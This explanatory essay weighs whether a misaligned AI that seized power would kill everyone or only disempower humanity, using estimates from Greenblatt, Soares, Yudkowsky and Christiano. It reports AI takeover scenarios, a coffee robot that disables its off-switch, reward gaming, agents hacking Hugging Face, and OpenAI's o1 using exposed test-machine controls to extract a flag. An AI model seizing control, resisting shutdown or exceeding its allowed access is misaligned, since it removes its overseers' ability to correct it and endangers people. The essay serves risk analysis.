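# Would a more capable rival intelligence kill humanity or only take control?

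## What separates extinction from takeover

If humanity faced a rival intelligence with its own goals and at least equal ability in planning, science and strategy, everyone might die, or people might survive but lose control of the world. Writers on the subject nearly always assume the rival is an artificial intelligence (AI). They ask how likely extinction would be if such a rival existed, and especially if it won.

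Public warnings have mentioned both outcomes, often without saying how they relate. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes two appeals from 2023. In a March open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked whether humanity should "risk loss of control of our civilization". Two months later, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

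The academic argument also leaves the difference between extinction and takeover unclear. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (David Thorstad, 2026) sets out a leading version, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in six steps: (1) by 2070 it becomes feasible to build powerful AI systems that pursue goals; (2) there are strong incentives to build them; (3) building ones with the right goals is much harder than building ones with wrong goals that still look attractive to use; (4) some of the systems with wrong goals seek power over people; (5) the problem grows until humanity has lost all power; and (6) that loss is an existential catastrophe. None of these steps includes anyone dying, so extinction needs a further argument.

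### Takeover, death and extinction

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research defines a takeover as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all the power that Earth-originating civilisations have. He counts an AI as misaligned if it ends up going egregiously against its developer's intentions and no other group of people controls it.

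The definition therefore excludes a dictator who conquers the world with an obedient AI, an AI that buys its power from people and largely keeps its side of the deals, and a future in which digital copies of human minds hold an appreciable share of power. Because of the clause about deals, a bargain that gave AIs power peacefully would make takeover less likely but would not change how deadly a takeover would be.

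Greenblatt's definition of death is broader than the ordinary one in some ways and narrower in others. If an AI rewired everyone's brain to make them adore it, he would count them as dead, because it had turned them into extremely different people without their informed consent. He counts uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as software, as death only if the person did not consent and would object on reflection.

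Extinction means that every human being in the universe is dead in this sense, because of the takeover and within 300 years of it. That window is long enough to include a population that dies out over several generations in a ruined climate, but not one that survives for four centuries first. Greenblatt also excludes cases in which people make an informed choice to stop existing or to change themselves into something hardly human. It would still count as extinction if an AI later simulated new people with no real connection to those now living.

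Mass death with survivors is a separate category from extinction. If 99.9% of eight billion people died, eight million would remain. Disempowerment is a third category, in which people are alive but have permanently lost any say over the future. Carlsmith uses the word more broadly, to include extinction, which is one reason arguments for disempowerment are so often mistaken for arguments for extinction.

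### What could happen to people after a takeover

People might die in the struggle for control, or afterwards as a by-product of industrial expansion, as AIs rapidly build more machines and use more energy, on Earth and then in space. But an AI with a small wish to keep people alive could act on it in several ways, which Redwood Research ranks by the resources they require. Uploading people's minds requires the least. Keeping living bodies in a shelter requires more, and the AI could still boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere outside. Preserving the Earth requires the most. People could then continue something like ordinary life, but without power over anything the AIs cared about. Greenblatt adds that some people might survive but meet a fate as bad as death, or worse.

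In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an AI truly indifferent to people would destroy them. In the comments, he allows that it might record people's brain-states and sell them to aliens, who might keep the revived humans in a kind of zoo, or that humanity might get a small future on an asteroid turned into a computer. He has not tried hard to work out which outcome is most likely. Greenblatt also sees a possible reason for sparing people in acausal trade, in which parties who cannot communicate cooperate by each acting on a prediction of what the other would do.

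Soares would call most of these fates death. He thinks that in every plausible continuation of humanity, something first consumes everyone's bodies, and if an AI built an improved imitation of humanity, he would say it had killed the original. By Greenblatt's definition, a person whom aliens revived from a recording might well have survived, if they were content with it on reflection. So two people could agree about every physical event after a takeover and still disagree about whether humanity had gone extinct, which explains part of the disagreement among published opinions.

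### What a rival would want

Most of the debate assumes the orthogonality thesis, which holds that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and that skill doesn't determine what the goal is. The standard example, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous, is an extremely capable AI that wants only to make paper clips. If the thesis is right, we can't infer from a rival's intelligence whether it would be kind or cruel.

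Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, and the psychologist Steven Pinker are two of the best-known sceptics about AI takeover, but they too accept that intelligence does not determine goals. Pinker, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots* (2018), calls goals "extraneous to the intelligence". LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argue in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. All three find this reassuring, because they think humans want to dominate as a result of evolving under competition, and a machine that people design need not share the urge.

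Pinker objects to one scenario of goal-driven AI, in which a system told to maintain the water level behind a dam follows the instruction literally and floods a town. He argues that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker meant. The usual reply draws on his own distinction between understanding what people want and wanting to give it to them. A system could understand that nobody wanted the town flooded and still have no motive to avoid flooding it.

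Another objection is that AI systems are tools and have no goals except those that people give them. Brookings raises this objection and responds that developers can give the wrong goal without noticing. In one case, researchers rewarded an agent for points in a racing game, and it learned to circle the course collecting them instead of finishing the race. A rival has "goals of its own" in the relevant sense if it pursues something other than what its makers intended, even if it has no free will.

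The other shared premise is instrumental convergence, the idea that whatever an agent's final goal, it will usually do better with more resources and with nobody able to stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrated this in a 2019 online argument, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. In his example, a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human has some small chance of switching it off first, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best policy for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though the robot has no hatred or survival instinct.

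A little algebra shows where the critics disagree with Russell. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the robot off. Leaving the human alone is worth 1 − *p*. Pressing the button is worth 1 − *c* − *h*, where *c* is what the robot expects to lose through retaliation and *h* is the penalty its designers have written into its objective for harming people. The robot presses the button when *p* > *c* + *h*. Russell's example sets *c* and *h* to zero, so the robot presses it whenever *p* is positive.

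Zador replied, in effect, that *c* is large because killing people invites retaliation. He added that a robot too strong for retaliation to threaten it would have gentler options, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a machine nobody can switch off is one of the things he wants to prevent. Both have a point. With Zador's force field, people would lose control of the robot, but everyone would live.

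LeCun replied that *h* is large, because designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguards out. He added that such derived goals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in ones. Russell pointed to Facebook, which by LeCun's own account had once maximised clicks and later stopped. Russell took this as evidence that people deploy bad objectives, while LeCun thought it showed that people correct them. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested that the two sides might differ only over how much risk is acceptable, with LeCun and Zador satisfied by a 99.9% chance of getting the values right and Russell not.

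Yann LeCun still isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, he told Forlini (2026) in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He blamed leaky test environments and poor oversight for the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and said the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them. A believer in instrumental convergence can accept that last point. Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI, argued in an earlier reply to LeCun that the worry is incidental harm to people from the pursuit of useful intermediate goals, not malevolence. Muehlhauser cites Russell's observation that a system optimising for some variables will often push variables left out of its objective to extremes. LeCun's confidence that better engineering would reliably prevent this goes well beyond what one diagnosed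 failure can support.

Thorstad makes the most careful attack on the premise, and he aims only at its strong form. The strong form says that many agents will pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, which is a much bolder claim than saying that power would help with many goals, or that many agents will pursue it. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Slightly wrong goals wouldn't be enough to make an AI disempower humanity, since an AI that overvalued green tea a little would be misaligned but harmless.

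Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, under most ways of shuffling an agent's rewards among possible states, the agent does better by keeping more options open, and shutdown leaves it only one. Thorstad does not think this shows how a real agent would behave, because an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large closed network of harmless states. By the same theorem, most agents would tend to enter Dreamland and stay there.

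The usual reply is that something gave Thorstad his scruples, and an AI might not acquire any. Soares thinks that making a very capable AI care about people even slightly, and keep caring after it reflects, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals in full. Thorstad is more hopeful that an AI can learn scruples. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It answered no and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understands the moral issue, but much weaker evidence of how a far more capable system would act if it could carry out such a plan.

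The arguments so far concern whether an AI would take over. Suppose one has, and so has pursued power to the catastrophic degree that Thorstad doubts. It still might not kill everyone, just as a robber may empty a bank without harming the clerks. The outcome now depends on how much weight the AI gives to human lives. Indifference means giving them no weight, for or against, while slight concern means giving people's survival a very small weight, such as a billionth of everything the AI cares about.

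### Splitting the probability

The overall probability of extinction is a sum:

P(extinction) = P(takeover) × P(extinction given takeover) + P(extinction by other routes)

Humanity could also go extinct if a failed takeover attempt killed everyone, or if people used an AI to make a weapon that did. The estimates of three hypothetical forecasters show what we can learn by separating extinction from takeover.

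| | Takeover | Extinction given takeover | Other routes | Extinction overall | Takeover or extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 10% | 90% | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Forecaster B | 30% | 30% | 1% | 10% | 31% |
| Forecaster C | 30% | 3% | 1% | 1.9% | 31% |

A and B give the same probability that AI will kill everyone, but B thinks a takeover is three times as likely as A does, and much less deadly. B agrees with C about the chance of losing control but thinks extinction is five times as likely as C does. The term "p(doom)" hides these differences because some people use it for extinction alone, which makes A and B look alike, while others use it for any permanent loss of control, which makes B and C look alike.

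Expected fatalities are the average share of people who die across possible outcomes, weighted by the probability of each. If a takeover were certain to kill 99% of people and spare the rest, expected fatalities would be 99%, but the probability of extinction would be zero. Greenblatt guesses that, if a takeover happens, expected fatalities are around 50% and the probability of extinction is around 25%.

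There are four main views on how likely extinction is. Some people expect it by default, because an indifferent AI would use up what people need to live or would kill them as a possible threat. Others expect people to survive, because sparing them would take so few resources that an AI with even slight concern for them would do it. A third group expects AIs and people to bargain and coexist, at least while no AI has a decisive advantage, meaning a lead so large that no opponent or coalition could stop it. A fourth group thinks that killing every person on the planet would be too hard even for a very capable rival.

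## The case that an indifferent rival would kill everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI make the best-known case for extinction by default, most recently in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), Soares says that if AIs don't care about us and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". Yudkowsky had made the same point earlier, saying that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but you are "made of atoms which it can use for something else".

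The argument can be written as an inequality. Let *s* be what the AI loses by leaving people alive, as a share of everything it could otherwise have. Let *u* be what living people are worth to it as a means to other things, for instance as workers or trading partners, and let *w* be the weight it gives to their survival for its own sake. The AI spares people when *w* + *u* > *s*. For an indifferent AI, *w* is zero. Soares and Yudkowsky think *u* is practically zero as well, because a very capable AI could make something more useful out of the same material. In that case, they only have to show that *s* is above zero.

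Soares illustrates the point about usefulness with cows. He thinks people keep cows largely because nobody yet knows how to rearrange a cow's parts into something more useful to them. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, the number of cows may collapse, as the number of horses did after the car. The rest of the argument depends on the assumption that people would have nothing to offer an AI in trade, which is disputed.

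### Burning the biosphere

Living things store energy, so an AI could use them as fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times as much energy as sunlight delivers to that area in a day, though he warns that he hasn't done the calculation for years. An AI that wanted to reach distant galaxies would value even a short head start from this energy, because galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands.

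Asteroids and the Sun offer far more energy than forests, but Soares argues that an AI could use the forests too. In his view, it would only need the biosphere to hold more energy than it takes to collect. A commenter objected that the biosphere took a long time to accumulate its energy and that an AI could burn it only once. Another answered that the AI could then install solar panels on the cleared land.

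By Soares's own figure, though, burning the whole biosphere would yield only about as much energy as ten days of the sunlight that reaches Earth. The Sun emits that much in less than half a millisecond. The fuel would matter to an AI that was still confined to Earth and in a hurry, but hardly at all to one that could already use the Sun's full output.

### Taking the Sun

The Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and the next star is about 4.25 light years away. *On Eating the Sun* connects this with the physicist Seth Lloyd's result that the maximum number of operations a computer can carry out per second is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted as much computation as possible would have a use for all of the Sun.

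An indifferent rival could surround the Sun with a Dyson sphere, which is a shell or swarm of solar collectors. Mercury, Venus and Mars together have enough material for a shell about four millimetres thick at Earth's distance from the Sun. The rival could instead take the Sun apart. Soares wrote a parable in which an AI pulls out the Sun's hydrogen to fuse it more efficiently, and the book's online supplement reprints it in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*

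Soares expects the biosphere to freeze when the AI encloses the Sun. Whether it would freeze depends on the design of the enclosure, because collectors inside Earth's orbit would have to radiate nearly all the energy they absorbed as heat, and some of that heat would reach Earth. But it would arrive as infrared, which plants can't use for photosynthesis, so the food supply would fail even if the planet stayed warm.

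An AI could avoid this by leaving a gap in the shell, and the cost of the gap is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius *r* of about 6.4 million metres, at a distance *d* of about 150 billion metres. The Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4π*d*², and Earth's disc covers π*r*² of it:

π*r*² / 4π*d*² = (*r* / 2*d*)² = (6.4 × 10⁶ / 3 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Leaving the gap would therefore use about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the AI's energy. Supporters of "effective accelerationism", who want AI development to go faster, often argue that superintelligences, meaning AIs far more capable than humanity, would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky answered them in a 2024 MIRI essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire,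 whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same share of that fortune is $77, which Arnault could easily afford to send you but won't.

Yudkowsky argues only that being able to afford something is no reason to buy it, not that Arnault never does any good. He says an AI that left the gap would do slightly worse at everything it cared about and get nothing in return. Random generosity wouldn't help much either. If Arnault gave $77 at a time to randomly chosen purposes, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible purposes than that.

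Yudkowsky adds that an AI that wanted people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, or roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches Earth. He concludes that people's survival depends almost entirely on whether the AI wants them alive, and very little on how much it has. This is right for an AI that cares nothing for people but misleading for one that cares a little, because the more an AI has, the smaller *s* becomes, and the less it needs to care before it leaves the gap.

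### Why an AI would want all of it

An AI content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to cover the Sun. Yudkowsky recognises that his argument depends on at least one AI wanting much more. His simplest reason for expecting one is commercial. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, its competitors would keep building AIs.

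Yudkowsky also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them tenacious. His example is OpenAI's model o1. In a 2024 computer-security test, o1 had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text, but a fault in the test kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network for the cause and found that a misconfiguration had left open the controls of the machine running the test. It used them to start a new copy of the software with a command that printed the hidden text. OpenAI had trained o1 by reinforcing chains of reasoning that reached correct answers, which taught it to notice errors, backtrack and try other approaches. Yudkowsky argues that the same habits led it to find a way around the broken test.

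None of this requires emotion. The chess program Stockfish has none, but it contests every pawn because its general search for winning positions leads it to. Someone could build a version that let its opponent have a pawn or two once a win was certain, but that version would be more complicated.

The o1 case is decent evidence that training produces persistence, but weak evidence that it produces a drive to acquire unlimited resources. The model took a surprising route to a limited goal, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it was trying to use the machine for anything else. An AI would try to use the whole Sun only if it had a goal it could never finish.

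Yudkowsky has two more technical arguments for expecting such a goal. One is that laziness may be unstable, because an AI that wanted only a good-enough result with little effort might find it easiest to build another AI that wasn't lazy. The other is that keeping a goal within limits of space, time and effort takes extra machinery, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce it. If training left an AI with a hundred strange wants, he thinks there would probably be at least one that a little more energy could always satisfy slightly better. This is a judgement, and he offers no measurement to support it. But one such want would be enough, so his opponents' case requires every one of the AI's wants to have a limit.

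### Heating the Earth

People could be dead long before any AI covered the Sun. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagrees with much of Soares's post, replied that climate damage from rapid industrial growth is a much more important danger than the Dyson sphere, and a more plausible one. Nearly all the energy that machines use becomes heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

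*The industrial explosion*, an essay on how AI could transform the physical economy, describes how such growth might work. Robot factories build more and better robot factories, which then do the same. If nothing interrupts the process, the number of machines and the energy they use keep doubling.

Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. Direct heating from human energy use is therefore negligible today. A warm body radiates power in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so Earth's temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it has to get rid of. The average surface temperature is now about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C. If the greenhouse effect keeps its present proportional strength, the temperature after *n* doublings of energy use is:

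*T* = 288 × (1 + 20 × 2ⁿ / 120,000)^(1/4) kelvin

| Doublings | Energy use (terawatts) | As a share of absorbed sunlight | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.02% | 15 °C |
| 8 | 5,120 | 4% | 18 °C |
| 10 | 20,480 | 17% | 26 °C |
| 11 | 40,960 | 34% | 37 °C |
| 12 | 81,920 | 68% | 55 °C |
| 13 | 163,840 | 137% | 84 °C |
| 14 | 327,680 | 273% | 127 °C |

After eleven doublings, the average surface temperature would match that of the human body. Most of the planet would be unlivable, though some people might survive near the poles or in cooled shelters. The surface would reach the boiling point of water after about 13.4 doublings. Waste heat would add only about three degrees over the first eight doublings, so an industry growing this way would look fairly harmless until a few doublings before most of the planet became unlivable.

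The formula leaves out feedbacks, and most of the obvious ones increase the warming. A warmer Earth has more water vapour in its air and releases methane from thawing permafrost, and both trap heat. The oceans would slow the warming, perhaps by decades, because they take a long time to heat up.

Fusion reactors, or power stations in space that beamed energy down, would add heat to the Earth's surface. Solar panels on the ground would add much less, because they mostly collect sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway. But panels alone could not support industry on the scale shown in the bottom rows of the table, and long before they reached their limit they would cover the land where people grow food.

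How soon this might happen depends on how fast the factories multiply. At 2% growth a year, energy use doubles every 35 years, so eleven doublings take nearly four centuries. If energy use doubled every year, they would take eleven years. An AI could avoid the problem by moving its industry into space, but an indifferent AI would move when building there became cheaper, regardless of how many people were dying on Earth.

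### Preventing a second superintelligence

Soares calls the conclusion overdetermined because he thinks an AI would have a reason to kill people even if it had no use for their sunlight or land. People who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if people alone did not. Soares thinks killing everyone would be easier than protecting all the AI's infrastructure against whatever people built next, and easier than monitoring everyone, since people would try to get around the monitoring.

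One commenter replied that a rival AI could police people with few resources by assigning several superintelligent guards to every human being. The guards would be copies of the AIs and robots that the rival was already using everywhere else, and the commenter estimated that they would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. Christiano agreed about the scale, and thinks that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of serious trouble from humanity to well below one in a billion.

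The arithmetic supports them if the AI already has far more energy than humanity uses today. Suppose the guards used 100 watts per person, as much as a human body does. The total would be 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output. If the AI had only humanity's current energy supply, the same guards would use 4% of it. The AI might also be fighting a war, and people might still be able to outwit its guards.

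Another commenter drew a similar distinction, arguing that an AI already far ahead would be much better than humanity at building the next generation of AIs, so its own successors would threaten it more than anything people built. On this view, Soares's argument applies mainly to the period before the AI's dominance is complete. Someone replied that an AI can have two problems at once, which is true, but the threat from human-built AIs can still be very small.

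The AI also wouldn't need to kill everyone. Another commenter pointed out that it could destroy all human technology, since eight billion people living like cavemen wouldn't build a superintelligence any time soon. Most of them would probably die without modern supply chains, but some would survive.

None of these replies gives a completely indifferent AI a reason to spare people, since it would only compare the effort of guarding them forever with the effort of killing them once. But they do show that, for an AI that had already won, the danger from a second superintelligence would be a weak reason to kill people, and even a slight wish to keep them alive could outweigh it.

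### The missing premise

Soares accepts that his post doesn't show that everyone will probably die. After Christiano and another commenter pressed him, he added a sentence at the top saying the post was about an AI "truly indifferent to humanity". He then acknowledged in the comments, "for the third time, with some exasperation", that the argument also needs the premise that an AI would not care about people at all, which he defends elsewhere.

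He and Yudkowsky have established that if an AI has full power, gives no weight to human life, has no use for living people and has at least one goal that more resources would always further, it will do things that kill everyone. This is hard to fault. But as the same commenter objected to Soares, indifference alone doesn't make people useless. An AI that cared nothing for people might still keep some alive for trade or scientific study, or because it was unsure how other powerful beings would react if it killed them.

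In the book's supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5* addresses the missing premise with two central points, that people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue that slight care wouldn't help unless it was exactly the right kind. For example, an AI might keep people but edit them to suit its taste, or hold them forever to the values of the 2020s. These would be terrible futures, but people held to old values would still be alive, so this part of the argument supports permanent loss of control better than it supports extinction.

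The outcome therefore depends on whether *w*, the weight the AI gives to people's survival, is exactly zero or only very small. Leaving a gap in the Dyson sphere would give up 4.5 parts in ten billion of the sun's energy. An AI that gave people's survival one billionth of the weight it gave to everything else would have reason to leave the gap open.

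## The case that sparing people would cost almost nothing

Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt accept that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would kill them, but they deny that a takeover would therefore almost certainly kill everyone. In a 2023 reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%. He complained that the post never asked how much an AI would gain by killing people, which he guessed was between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources. In his 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt also estimated that sparing people would take well under a billionth of an AI's resources.

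Christiano and Greenblatt both think that sparing people would mainly delay an AI. An AI that expanded its industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate, so to keep people alive it would have to slow down or stop to protect them. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year, or only hours or days if AI progress were as fast as MIRI expects. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year.

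### What a month's delay costs

Delay matters to an AI that wants as much of the universe as possible, because the expansion of space keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that light leaving Earth today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. There are about 20 billion galaxies within that distance, and the limit shrinks by about one light year every year. Since the volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, the share of the volume lost each year is three times the share of the radius:

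3 × 1 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

An AI that delayed for a year would lose one part in 5.5 billion of what it could reach, which Ord rounds to one in five billion, or about three galaxies. In a month it would lose a twelfth as much, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹. It could wait five and a half years before it lost a billionth, so the figures from Christiano and Greenblatt hold up well for an AI that cares only about how much it gets in the end.

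This would hold even if the AI's ships traveled much slower than light, because Ord finds that the proportion lost to delay is about the same at any speed above 2% of the speed of light. He assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts, but warns that the science isn't settled.

Ord concludes that a year's wait would be worthwhile for humanity if it improved the chance of success by even one part in five billion. An AI could use the same reasoning against people. If leaving them alive added one part in a billion to its risk of failure, the AI would lose as much as it would from five and a half years of delay. The argument that an AI would give up almost nothing by sparing people therefore also depends on Christiano's claim that it could guard against humanity almost perfectly with less than a trillionth of its resources.

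### Three ways to spare people

To shelter people, an AI could expand at full speed until it had enough factories to build the shelters, pause while it moved everyone in, and then resume expanding. In the comments on his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt estimates that this would probably delay it by less than a month. To preserve the Earth, it would have to do more of its expansion in space, which he thinks would probably delay it by less than a year and almost certainly by less than three. A commenter suspected that the delay might be hard to avoid if the AI had to start its Dyson sphere from the Moon and Mercury instead of the Earth.

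Greenblatt gives a resource cost for uploading, about a trillionth, which at Ord's rate is the same as two days' delay.

| What the AI does | Probable delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads people | about 2 days | about 1 trillionth |
| Shelters people | under a month | under 15 trillionths |
| Preserves the Earth | under a year | under 180 trillionths |

Even a three-year delay to preserve the Earth would cost only about half a billionth.

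Once the delay is over, leaving people the space they live in means giving up almost none of the reachable resources. If every reachable galaxy had a hundred billion stars, as ours does, giving people a whole star would use about 5 × 10⁻²² of all the reachable stars. A month's delay loses about thirty billion times as much.

Uploading people may save an AI less than the table suggests. Greenblatt says in the comments that the AI would still have to gather people and scan their brains before its industry killed them, which might take about as long as moving them into shelters. It would then gain very little by uploading people against their will. The commenter thought a slightly kind AI might do so anyway, because wanting to keep people exactly as they are is such a specific preference. Greenblatt answered that respecting the wishes of people who regard uploading as death is a fairly natural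 form of kindness. He would also count an upload as dead if the AI paused it permanently, but he expects that an AI with any motive to run uploads would run them, since doing so takes so few resources.

### How little concern would be enough

If sheltering people takes only 15 trillionths of an AI's resources, the AI would need to give their survival a weight of less than a billionth to save them.

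Christiano compares this with human spending, where a trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year. He thinks most societies would pay much more than that for many things they hardly care about, including helping aliens, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. On the same scale, a month's delay would cost humanity about $1,500 a year, and a year's delay about $18,000. Humanity as a whole spends far more than $18,000 a year on obscure causes, even if the billionaire in Yudkowsky's example won't send $77 to a stranger.

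Christiano points out that a small dislike of people would be just as decisive. So would a small wish to turn the Earth in particular into a giant data centre. One of Greenblatt's commenters imagined an AI that killed everyone while acting on a slight urge to make the Earth more beautiful or its economy larger. Greenblatt replied that an AI could do something terrible to the planet and still keep people alive using few resources.

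The same commenter also made a more damaging objection, that caring slightly about something is different from giving it a slight share of your resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you spend your whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that valued every extra galaxy as much as the last would compare sheltering people with whatever else it could do with the same resources. It would lose about 0.3 of a galaxy, or thirty billion stars, from a month's delay, so it would shelter people only if it valued them more than those stars.

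A reader of the Redwood Research post described an AI that loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains a thousand for each star it uses. The reader thought this AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing everyone. At Ord's rate, however, it would wait only about twelve minutes, because it would lose eight billion units by killing eight billion people and about thirty trillion by delaying for a month.

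Greenblatt replied that by slight concern he means a willingness to give up a billionth of whatever the AI has, however rich it is. He thinks people often care in this way, since even someone fairly utilitarian probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. His critics thought this was a human quirk that a superintelligence was unlikely to share. The motive Greenblatt describes exists, at least in people, but it is much more specific than caring a little. An AI could prefer that people lived and still kill them all if the universe turned out to be so large that the AI valued a billionth of it more than their lives.

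### Greenblatt's estimate

Greenblatt's probabilities all assume that a takeover has happened, and he calls them guesses. He begins with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because it cares about them or because someone else would reward it for sparing them. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive isn't enough. The AI might be impatient, it might be racing other AIs, or it might never get round to acting on something so minor. That leaves

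0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

or about a 70% chance that small motives exist and save most people from the industrial expansion.

He also gives a 30% chance that the AI's motive is strong, which he defines as more than a thousandth of everything it cares about. A strong motive would probably overcome the obstacles that stop a small one, so he cuts the 20% to 15%. The chance of survival rises to 0.85 × 0.85, or 72%. It rises a little further because some AIs might not want to expand quickly. He ends up with a 25% chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

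Greenblatt doesn't explain how he gets from 25% to 15%. But 15% is also the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, and he agrees that such an AI would kill everyone. The other ten percentage points would then be cases in which the AI has some motive to spare people but saves only some of them.

Two other dangers add to the total. He gives a 4% chance that the AI drives humanity extinct because it wants to kill people or change them beyond recognition. Training that heavily involved people could perhaps give it strange preferences about them, though he thinks an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific. If the expansion doesn't cause extinction, he gives a 5% chance that the takeover does, and expects the takeover to kill about a quarter of people on average.

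Adding 15%, 4% and 5% gives 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, so his expected fatalities are:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

He therefore expects about half of all people to die even though he thinks that humanity would probably survive.

### If the AI probably doesn't care

The total depends mostly on the 85%. The reader who described the AI with a thousand units for each star put that figure at 10–15% at most. That reader thought any training good enough to make an AI value people for their own sake would probably have prevented the takeover, and attributed most of the 10–15% to future trade with aliens.

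To see how much this matters, let *c* be the probability that the AI has any motive to spare people, and suppose that everyone dies whenever it has none. If the other two dangers stay at 4% and 5% and are independent, then:

P(extinction given takeover) = 1 − *c* × 0.96 × 0.95 ≈ 1 − 0.91*c*

| Chance of any motive to spare people (*c*) | Extinction given takeover | Expected fatalities |
|---|---|---|
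| 85% | 22% | 50% |
| 35% | 68% | 79% |
| 15% | 86% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 94% |

The expected fatalities here use Greenblatt's assumption that 35% of people die if humanity survives. Each ten-point drop in *c* raises the probability of extinction by about nine points. Two people who accept the rest of Greenblatt's argument but disagree about *c* could put the probability of extinction at 22% and 91%.

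The 35% row comes from what Greenblatt later wrote in the comments on his Redwood Research post. He put the chance that an AI would care enough about people for its own reasons to spare them at about 35%. He put the chance that trade with outside parties would give it enough reason to spare them at about 75%, if the AI cares about such trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 84%, very close to his original figure, but he agrees that they are correlated, which lowers the combined chance. Without the trade, his figures imply that extinction is more likely than not. He also raised his estimate of the chance that the industrial expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, while leaving the chance of something like extinction at about 25%.

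John Clark Levin, in a 2026 reply to Greenblatt, thinks outcomes in which billions die and billions live are much less likely than Greenblatt does. He gives a 29% chance that a superintelligence kills everyone or keeps only a tiny remnant, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If an AI takes over, he puts expected deaths at about 89% of people. He compares this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, though about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. The comparison is loose, as he admits, because nobody chooses who survives a crash. An AI with a slight concern for people might save only those it could shelter with few resources, which is the kind of middle outcome that Levin thinks is rare.

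### Impatient AIs

Ord's figures are for an AI that values a galaxy equally whenever it gets it. An AI that preferred its rewards sooner would lose much more from delay. If it discounted the future by 1% a year, a month's delay would lose it about 0.08% of everything it valued, more than fifty million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. A concern for people of one billionth would be far too small to outweigh that loss, and even Greenblatt's strong concern of one thousandth would only just be enough.

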